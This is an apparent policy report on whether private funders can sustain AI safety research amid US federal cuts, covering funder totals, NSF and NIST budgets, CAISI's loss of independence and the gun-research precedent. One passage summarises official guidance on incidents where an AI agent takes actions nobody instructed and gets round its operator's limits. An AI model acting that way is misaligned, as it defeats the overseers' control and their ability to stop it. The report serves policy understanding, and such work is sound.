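# Whether nongovernmental funding can sustain AI safety research when public programmes are cut

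## Who pays for AI safety research, and what the research needs

AI safety research is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including how to test them and how to make them behave as intended. Governments, charitable foundations, companies and universities all pay for it, and any of them can stop. When a government stops, nongovernmental funders may take over all, some or none of the work it paid for. How much they take over depends partly on how much money they have, and partly on whether money was the main thing the government supplied.

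Alignment researchers look for training methods that make AI models pursue what their developers and users intend. Control researchers assume that such training may have failed, and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage a misbehaving model could do. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computations and work out why it gives the answers it does.

Other researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. The evaluator picks a capability, such as breaking into computer networks, writes tasks that require it, lets the model attempt them many times with suitable tools, and compares the scores with those of human experts or earlier models. In a human uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between their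 results is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects of both kinds, supported by a fund of AI developers and philanthropies. The University of Illinois is testing how well AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) can carry out cyberattacks, and a firm called Nemesys Insights is running an uplift study.

The results matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers write safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is only as good as its tests, so governments and outside researchers want to run their own.

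### Four sources of money

Governments fund AI safety research by running institutes with their own technical staff and by making grants to universities. The main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main federal funders of university computing research, announced $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from a private foundation. A newer federal programme, AI Forge, brings together NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and works with CAISI. Its current call offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year.

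Philanthropic money comes mostly from a few technology fortunes. The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which draws mainly on the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on which grants to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, who made his money at Skype. The OpenAI Foundation, a much richer newcomer, is the nonprofit that holds roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Much of this wealth rises and falls with the value of AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) ties the next large increase in funding to two stock market listings.

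Companies mainly fund their own safety teams, and lists of grants don't include that spending. They also give smaller amounts of money and computing power to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, distributed most of it in 2024 and 2025, and has announced no grantees since.

Universities contribute salaries, buildings, students and some of their own research money. American universities spent about $109 billion on research in all fields in fiscal year 2023, according to the NSF's annual survey. The federal government paid for about 55% of this, the universities themselves about 25%, and nonprofits and businesses about 6% each. A 10% cut in that federal funding would remove about $6 billion, roughly what nonprofits give to university research in a year. Compared with other sciences, AI safety gets an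 unusually large share of its outside money from philanthropy.

Philanthropists also choose differently from federal agencies. In *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024), Louis Shekhtman, Alexander Gates and Albert-László Barabási used American tax filings to map nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. They found that donors favour nearby institutions and tend to keep supporting those they have already funded. The second tendency is reassuring for a laboratory that already has a patron, but one that has relied on federal grants, in a region with few foundations, can expect less help from either.

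### What each funder gives

Manifund, a small grant-making platform, compiles the fullest current list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from public records, job advertisements and some private communication. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses. The table below starts from the bulletin's update of 1 November 2026 and adds the Hewlett Foundation and the two government institutes, which the bulletin does not rank.

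| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | over $1bn | Listed grants for 2025; for 2026, commitments it was on track to make, some covering several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | none for AI safety | $250m | Manifund's estimate; the Foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Grants it directed for donors; the 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page since taken down |
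| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended or expected grants, most but not all of them about AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | A grant programme for 2025; an estimate for 2026 |
| Hewlett Foundation | – | $20m | Half announced, half planned; covers biotechnology and quantum computing too |
| UK AISI | £15m | over £27m | Its Alignment Project only, at launch and now; the pool includes private money |
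| CAISI | – | – | Congress allowed up to $10m in fiscal year 2024, for the centre's own work |

Two other foundations would rank high by expected 2026 giving. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas, and Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, aims to mobilise about the same. Foundation grants go to other organisations, whereas CAISI's appropriation pays for staff inside government, so a small public budget can pay for functions that no grant covers.

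The thirteen rows of the Manifund bulletin add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less certain, because about $650 million of it, roughly a third, consists of an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the plans of Macroscopic and Astralis, and a Longview target that has since disappeared. Both totals depend heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total.

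Even the most reliable entry needs careful reading. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The higher figure of $409 million comes from the public lists of two of its funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks. Those lists omit some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Commitments may also cover several years. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years, and its grant to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is more than $70 million over two. A commitment total for 2026 therefore includes money that researchers will spend in 2028.

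The gap between money promised and money paid is widest at the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held that sum at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, for all causes. By late September 2026 it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. By December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. Only part of this goes to AI safety. The safety of models falls under "AI resilience", one of the Foundation's three priority programmes, which also covers defences against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. In June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million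 in resilience grants, but in November it had still not named the recipients.

Larger pledges are further from becoming researchers' salaries. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) puts the combined pledges of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at nearly $300 billion, and notes that the two AI companies have given no detailed plans for spending theirs. The Hewlett Foundation's pledge (2026) is smaller but more definite. It promised $100 million over five years for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, an average of $20 million a year across all three. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but as far as Manifund could tell, the money never arrived. The announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

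The totals also count some money more than once, because some funders give to other funders. Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants and has its own row in the bulletin. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors, pays out part of its money through Manifund, and both are listed. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grant rounds, expects to distribute $45 million, some of it left over from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose successor is listed separately. Manifund judges that the overlaps do not change the overall picture, which seems right, since the rows concerned are small compared with Coefficient's.

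A different overlap does matter when counting independent donors. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of SFF's main round for 2026, and both he and Tallinn are also giving through Lightcone Commons. The dollars are separate but come from the same two fortunes, so three rows in a table offer less protection against one donor's change of mind than they appear to. Coefficient Giving is trying to widen its donor base, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation.

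Adding recipients' accounts to funders' accounts makes the double counting much worse. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the companies' AI Safety Fund among the sources. Each of those funders reports the same grants in its own total. Public and private accounts also overlap, because money in UK AISI's Alignment Project can appear in a company's announcement, a foundation's annual report and a government's. The project began with £15 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, and has since grown to more than £27 million with money from Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Canada has also joined the coalition, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks,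 2026) describes four projects that the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute is funding as part of it.

Spending on AI safety has clearly grown over ten years, though the figures are uncertain. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, and its successor committed $352 million in just one month, August 2026. Definitions widened over this period, so the true growth is probably somewhat less steep. Not everyone has benefited. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year up to 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

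Critics of the field have also added up its funding. In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, put the total at about $2.9 billion. Fortune (2025) had reported an earlier version of her count, at more than $1 billion, which David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, used to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The earlier count covered a small circle of donors over many years, and included think tanks and campaigners for strict regulation or a moratorium as well as research groups. Critics can fairly use such a total to show how few donors built the field, but it can't be compared with a government's annual research budget because it combines advocacy with laboratory work and old grants with new ones. The database that Manifund launched in August 2026 tracks $3.5 billion in grants going back to 2007, so that total doesn't measure yearly spending either.

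### What the research needs, and what money can buy

AI safety research needs salaries, computing power, access to the models, confidential government knowledge, independence from the companies under test, and a way to get its findings into law. Private donors can supply some of these much more fully than others.

Salaries are the easiest need for private donors to meet. FAR.AI planned to use its new commitments to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise pay so that they can compete for staff. Donors can also move fast. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. But people are scarcer than money. Coefficient describes its own staff time as the main limit on its work, and reports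 more promising projects than people to carry them out. If a government dismissed fifty experienced evaluators, a foundation could afford to hire them, but it would have to recruit them before AI companies did.

Computing power can also be bought, and researchers receive much of it as donations. Amazon's cloud division offered computing credits to the Alignment Project, and the chip maker Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Both companies sell to the AI industry, so donations that relieve a shortage of computing power may also make researchers less independent of that industry.

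Model access means having permission and the technical means to test a model, sometimes before release or with its safeguards switched off. Anyone with a credit card can test a model already on sale, but the more informative tests need the developer's consent, because a released model may refuse a dangerous request that it could fulfil, and because results that arrive after release come too late to change the decision to release. Donors can try to encourage consent. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies, with outside supervision, to look for security failures before a model goes into use. Companies can ignore the prize, however. A government has more leverage because it can offer benefits such as advice from its security agencies and, as a last resort, legislate.

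Classified knowledge is even harder for donors to obtain. To judge how dangerous a model's answer about building a nuclear device or making a nerve agent is, an evaluator has to know whether it is correct, and part of that knowledge is in classified files or known to people with security clearances. A foundation can hire former officials, but they remain bound by secrecy, and it cannot grant clearances or declassify anything. This secrecy limits donors less in work on biological risks, where more of the relevant science is public and private groups such as SecureBio do serious work, and less still in cybersecurity, where much of the best expertise is commercial.

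Safety research also needs independence, which funding can either create or destroy. A third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models and is neither their developer nor a government, needs income that does not depend on pleasing the developer. Philanthropy can provide it if the philanthropist has no stake in the result. Some funders have written rules to avoid such a stake. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default donates any shares it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it gains nothing when those companies prosper. A company that funds research can also agree by contract not to control the findings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the terms of OpenAI's commitment to research on AI and children left the teams in control of their conclusions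 and free to publish negative findings. Such terms protect a grant already made but do not assure researchers of the next one, so a team that expects to apply again may still have a reason to please the company.

Finally, safety research needs a route into law, and a budget is a poorer guide to whether this need is met than to any of the others. Researchers who find a danger need someone with the authority to act on it, such as a regulator who can set a standard or a legislature that can require testing. Funders can pay for the preparation. FAR.AI is starting a team to turn technical results into policy proposals, Coefficient has hired a head of AI policy in Washington, and part of Hewlett's initiative supports work on rules for new technologies in US states and allied countries. But officials make the decision, and visible funding can count against the work when they consider it, as Sacks's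 use of the Weiss-Blatt figures showed. A public institute starts closer to the decision because its staff already work for the government that has to make it.

### Four ways in which a government withdraws

A government can cut public research by reducing an institution's budget, or by taking away its staff, its permission to publish, or its mandate. These cuts often happen together, but each removes something different that the research needs, and so leaves a different gap for private money.

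When a legislature cuts a research budget but does nothing else, the researchers, their equipment and their research questions remain. A university team that loses a federal grant can continue with a foundation's grant if one arrives before its members find other jobs. Replacing the funding in such cases depends mostly on how much money is available and how quickly it arrives. A large philanthropic funder could cover CAISI's current appropriation many times over, but the law would determine whether the centre could accept the money and on what terms.

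Losing staff can do harm out of proportion to the payroll saving. An agency may keep its appropriation and still lose its experts through dismissals, hiring freezes or resignations. A donor can pay for them to work at a nonprofit, where they keep their skills but generally lose their clearances, their authority to request information and their working relations with other agencies. An outside group may then employ much the same people as the old public team and be unable to run the same tests.

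Officials can restrict what a public programme publishes without cutting its budget or staff. They may block or delay a report, or forbid employees to discuss a subject, and outsiders may not learn that any research needs replacing. A donor can pay another team to repeat the study, which works well if the data are public and a commercial version of the model is good enough. This fails if the original team had privileged access, because the donor cannot get the same evidence.

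A government can change a testing centre's mandate without cutting its staff, and may even raise its budget. It might tell the centre to concentrate on helping industry, or on threats from foreign models, and to leave other risks alone. Privately funded researchers outside the centre can take up the abandoned questions and may answer them just as well. But the centre no longer has any duty to use their answers, so the researchers have to find another official, another legislature or the companies themselves to act on their findings.

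## The US federal cuts and the AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for deep cuts at NSF and NIST, and Congress refused most of them. Researchers still lost funding because NSF cancelled or suspended grants it had already awarded. The administration also dismissed the new head of CAISI and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI's budget stayed level, and members of both parties were trying to raise it.

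### What the White House proposed and what Congress enacted

The president proposes a federal budget each year, but Congress writes the spending laws. Committees in the House and the Senate draft separate bills, the two chambers agree on one version, and the president signs it. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress often finishes months late. In the meantime, it keeps agencies running under a stopgap law, usually at the previous year's funding level.

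For fiscal year 2026 the administration proposed to cut NSF by 57%. Negotiators from both parties settled in January 2026 on $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. That was less than 4% below the $9.1 billion NSF had received the year before. The administration also sought to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work. A summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee puts NIST's total in the final bill at $1.847 billion, far above the previous year's.

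That total makes NIST look much richer than it is. Thomas Gates and Christopher Szakal, who run the agency's budget and policy offices, report in *NIST Budget Update* (2026) that about $663 million of it is earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular projects, largely outside the agency. Without earmarks, NIST received $1,183.9 million for 2026, about 2% more than the $1,157.0 million it received for 2025. The increase went into buildings, while funding for NIST's laboratories, which house its AI work, fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

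The administration again proposed cuts for fiscal year 2027, asking Congress to reduce NSF's budget by 55% and NIST's by 28%. The table compares this request with what Congress enacted before and with the bills now under negotiation. The NSF figures for 2026 and 2027 come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

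| | NIST, without earmarks | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $1,157.0m | $9.1bn |
| 2026, enacted | $1,183.9m | $8.75bn |
| 2027, White House request | $854.0m | $3.96bn |
| 2027, House committee's bill | $1,025.2m | $7bn |
| 2027, Senate committee's bill | about $1.1bn, possibly with some earmarks | $8.83bn |

The House committee would give NIST more money than the White House proposed, but the extra money would not go to research. More than half of the administration's proposed cut would come from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. The House committee kept that programme and gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the president requested. It approved the bill by 32 votes to 28. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) describes the bill as a 31% cut to the science agencies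 it covers, and predicts that the House and Senate figures will converge in the final negotiations.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the bill on 12 November. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes AI among the fields in which it wants NSF and NIST to strengthen American competitiveness. According to the committee's summary, the bill would keep both agencies' funding close to current levels. By late November the chambers had not agreed. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that a stopgap law freezes spending until 11 December, and that many Democrats would rather extend the freeze until January, when they take control of both chambers. Without a deal or an extension, agencies without a budget would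 have to close, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

Two years of requests to cut NSF's budget by more than half have therefore reduced it by about 4% so far. A private donor who read those requests in 2025 might have set aside money to rescue university computing departments from a collapse that did not happen.

### Grants lost despite the appropriation

Congress sets NSF's budget, but NSF chooses the projects and can end a grant early. Researchers can therefore lose their grants even in a year when the agency keeps nearly all of its budget. In *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (2026), Noam Ross of Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled federal grants, describes mass terminations at NSF and the National Institutes of Health in 2025, which had largely stopped by early 2026. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saying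 the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. In May Grant Witness found the first outright termination of an NSF grant since 2025, apparently aimed at work on diversity.

Outsiders can't reliably count the awards on AI safety, deepfakes or trustworthy AI that were lost in the cuts. Ross names no AI safety award and describes the Berkeley grants as covering a wide range of subjects. NSF last updated its public list of terminated grants in June 2025, and suspensions never appear in public grant records because they are not final decisions. A foundation that wanted to replace the lost awards would have to find them mostly by word of mouth.

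NSF had already terminated two of the 18 suspended Berkeley grants in 2025, then restored them under a court order that researchers won in *Thakur v. Trump*. The restored federal funding lasted less than a year. Suspension also makes it harder for private funders to decide whether to step in. A terminated project needs a new sponsor, but a suspended one might get its federal money back the next month, so a donor may end up paying for work that NSF was about to fund again.

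New grants matter at least as much as old ones, because most grants last only a few years. Ross found that by May 2026 the number of new NSF awards had "slowed to a trickle". The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying, redirecting or not spending the money they receive. The senators' draft for 2027 would require NSF to publish its calls for proposals on time and agencies to report on their spending plans. It also records the committee's alarm at the dismissal of the entire National Science Board, which oversees NSF.

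Political control over individual grants may tighten further. The White House budget office wants rules that would give political appointees more say in choosing grants and stop recipients from spending on anything that conflicts with the administration's policies. Congress has blocked those rules until at least 11 December, but according to Education Week, the Senate's bill does not appear to extend the block. If the rules take effect, a full NSF budget would offer less security to a researcher whose subject the administration dislikes.

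### CAISI's small budget and the attempts to raise it

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, under President Biden, and AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions the executive order behind such changes, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

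Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a maximum. In the statement accompanying that year's law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST's slides list the centre's current funding as $11.0 million, with no explanation of the difference.

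CAISI also has a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre received $10 million over two years, bringing its resources for 2026 to about $15 million. Even so, by Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

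The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by $115 million. According to Gates and Szakal, CAISI would use the extra money to test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, study Chinese frontier models, and assess the state of AI progress. Much of this is recognisably safety research, but the money would also fund work to promote American AI abroad and help the United States dominate the market.

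In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law. The centre now has no statute of its own, so an administration could reorganise or close it much more easily than an agency that Congress created. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

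Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, the figure was also low because a House rule limited such bills to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can evaluate AI models earn far more in industry, and that he wanted to bring them into government for limited periods.

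None of these increases had become law by late November 2026. While the stopgap lasts, CAISI will generally have to operate at last year's funding level.

### What CAISI lost without a budget cut

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in November, mentions other departures but doesn't say how many. CAISI still employed respected researchers in the middle of the year, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

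In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. This left the public without an official account of what those companies had agreed to, though two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

The larger change came in June. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security instructing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies would also decide which models were capable enough to be covered, and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. About a week later, news organisations reported that the administration had told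 CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this account, which came from several unnamed people.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed public description of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. The case is weaker for some of the work that CAISI had published. In September 2025 and May 2026 it released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models and describing their security weaknesses. CAISI was warning American businesses about a foreign product, which is consistent with the administration's own aims.

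Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made much the same case in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported its new role, but argued that CAISI's public findings helped outside researchers and steered companies away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish. In August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The news agency reported on 8 November that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

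CAISI still issues some guidance, however. On 16 October it published advice with the NSA and CISA on what AI developers should do when a model misbehaves during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains how the guidance differs from ordinary cybersecurity rules, which deal with attacks on computer systems. The new guidance covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and gets round the limits its operator set. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. Under the guidance, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them, and should be able to shut an agent down quickly.

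This is AI control research in the form of official advice, and CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models to write it. The advice is voluntary and general. It can help a company prepare for an incident, but it doesn't show customers whether a model they are about to buy has failed a test, as the assessments CAISI used to publish could.

The centre has also had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology a few days before the models went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The argument was among senior figures in the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, along with business leaders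 the president listened to. Even with much more funding, CAISI would have had no legal power to make any of them consider its findings.

The federal initiatives of autumn 2026 have brought the centre closer to the White House but have done little to clarify its role. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new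 Super Intelligence Force. CAISI has some part in the administration's plans for testing models before release, but the White House has not said how it will check whether companies keep the voluntary promises they made in a September accord.

People outside government disagree about whether the move will help. Some told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter to be settled in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection would still apply if CAISI's testing improved, because an assessment that only the White House reads is of little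 use to a hospital choosing an AI system.

Outside groups can replace part of what CAISI used to publish. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so an independent laboratory with enough computing power could run similar tests and publish the results. But outsiders need the developer's permission to test unreleased American models. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluators, but the companies can limit what those evaluators see or do without them, according to the Associated Press. The closest substitute for CAISI in testing unreleased models has so far been another government. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their 2026 models, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

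### A joint programme that ended

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was partly privately funded from the start. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers, which was the private share of NSF's $20 million for AI safety. In one announcement, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each.

A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, that learns part of its behaviour from data. Engineers usually judge the trained part by its score on a fixed set of test cases, but a car can score well and still fail in a situation the test cases did not include. NSF therefore asked applicants for stronger evidence that a system would stay within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. Applicants had to state exactly what they were guaranteeing and support it with experiments, mathematical proof or both.

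Most of the winning projects concerned machines in the physical world. Researchers at Princeton planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. A University of Virginia team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and use them to strengthen the software. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems. Two projects related more closely to the models that now worry governments. One, at Harvard, was on the theory of safe generative AI, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, was on controlling what AI programs generate.

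NSF has since archived the programme. Its page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* gives no reason and lists no successor. The programme may have reached its planned end, since NSF had announced money for two years, 2023 and 2024. The evidence doesn't support counting it among the Trump administration's cuts.

A lack of private money probably doesn't explain this. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than thirty times as much to AI safety and related work as the 11 projects received. But NSF ran the programme, and only NSF could issue another call for proposals under its name. A foundation that co-funds a public programme can support research through it only for as long as the agency wants to continue. To keep the work going afterwards, the foundation would have had to start its own programme, find reviewers, and attract robotics and power engineers who may never have applied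 to an AI safety funder.

No private funder appears to have taken over the whole programme. Individual teams may have found other support, and the federal AI Forge programme is a newer source of funding. Its awards are larger than the old programme's average but last only a year, while doctoral students need funding for several years.

### Shared computing for universities

University researchers also depend on the federal government for access to computing power. The National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers and students shared access to computers, data and software that their own institutions can't afford. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has not yet become a permanent programme. On the day the House science committee approved the CAISI bill, it also voted 29–0 for a bill that would write the resource into law. Obernolte, who sponsored both bills, warned that otherwise advanced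 AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reports. The vote did not itself provide any money.

Private donors could pay for much of this computing, but they normally choose which laboratories to help, and often pick nearby or familiar ones. A national resource could accept applications from any university, including one with no wealthy donor nearby. A foundation could do the same if it were willing to fund a common pool and let others decide who uses it. The main plan for making such a pool permanent in the United States is still the bill in Congress.

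## US gun violence research after Congress restricted it in 1996

The cuts to American AI research are too recent to show whether private funders can support a field for decades, but gun violence research has a longer record. In 1996 Congress restricted how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, could use its money for injury research, and did not set aside money for gun research again until December 2019. Meanwhile, a few foundations, some universities and eventually three states helped a small group of researchers continue. The field survived, but it stayed far smaller than one would expect given the number of gun deaths, and it lacked good national data.

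### How a ban on advocacy stopped research

In 1993 the physician Arthur Kellermann and his colleagues published a CDC-funded study linking guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun owners' lobby, responded by pressing Congress to close the CDC's injury centre. Congress kept the centre open, but the spending law for fiscal year 1997 barred it from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". This condition is known as the Dickey Amendment, after the Arkansas Republican Jay Dickey. The same law moved $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, exactly what the agency had spent on gun research the year before, to research on traumatic brain injury.

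The wording did not prohibit research, but it did not define promotion, and a finding that guns in the home are dangerous can sound like an argument for gun control. CDC officials had also just seen Congress take away money after one unwelcome study. Kellermann later wrote that no federal employee was willing to risk a career, or the agency's funding, to find out what the clause allowed. David Hemenway, who directs Harvard's injury research centre, told the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact that the CDC always had some freedom to fund gun studies, but expected to be "hauled before Congress and threatened with reduced funding" if the results displeased gun owners. By 2012 the agency's spending on the subject had fallen by 96%, according to a University of Washington thesis, *Firearm Injury and Violence Research Articles in Health Sciences* (Gurrey, 2020).

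The NRA held that "tax dollars should not be used to take sides in a policy debate", a position it repeated to Mother Jones for *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*. Supporters of that position pointed to Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre in the 1990s and had called for Americans to change their view of guns as they had changed their view of cigarettes. That was a fair reason to worry about officials campaigning, but a narrow rule against campaigning could have addressed the worry without the loss of research money. Dickey later said he regretted his part in stopping the research and had only wanted to keep the money out of advocacy.

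Some federal funding continued. The amendment did not apply to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also paid for gun studies, often within larger projects on suicide, alcohol or adolescent health. It continued to do so after Congress added similar wording to the NIH budget for 2012.

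### How far the field fell behind

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence* (Stark and Shah, 2017), a short paper in the medical journal *JAMA*. It covers the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014, with the federal research funding and number of scientific papers for each up to 2015. Stark and Shah fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of funding to the logarithm of the death rate, and used it to predict how much funding a cause would normally receive given its death rate. They fitted a second line to predict the number of papers in the same way.

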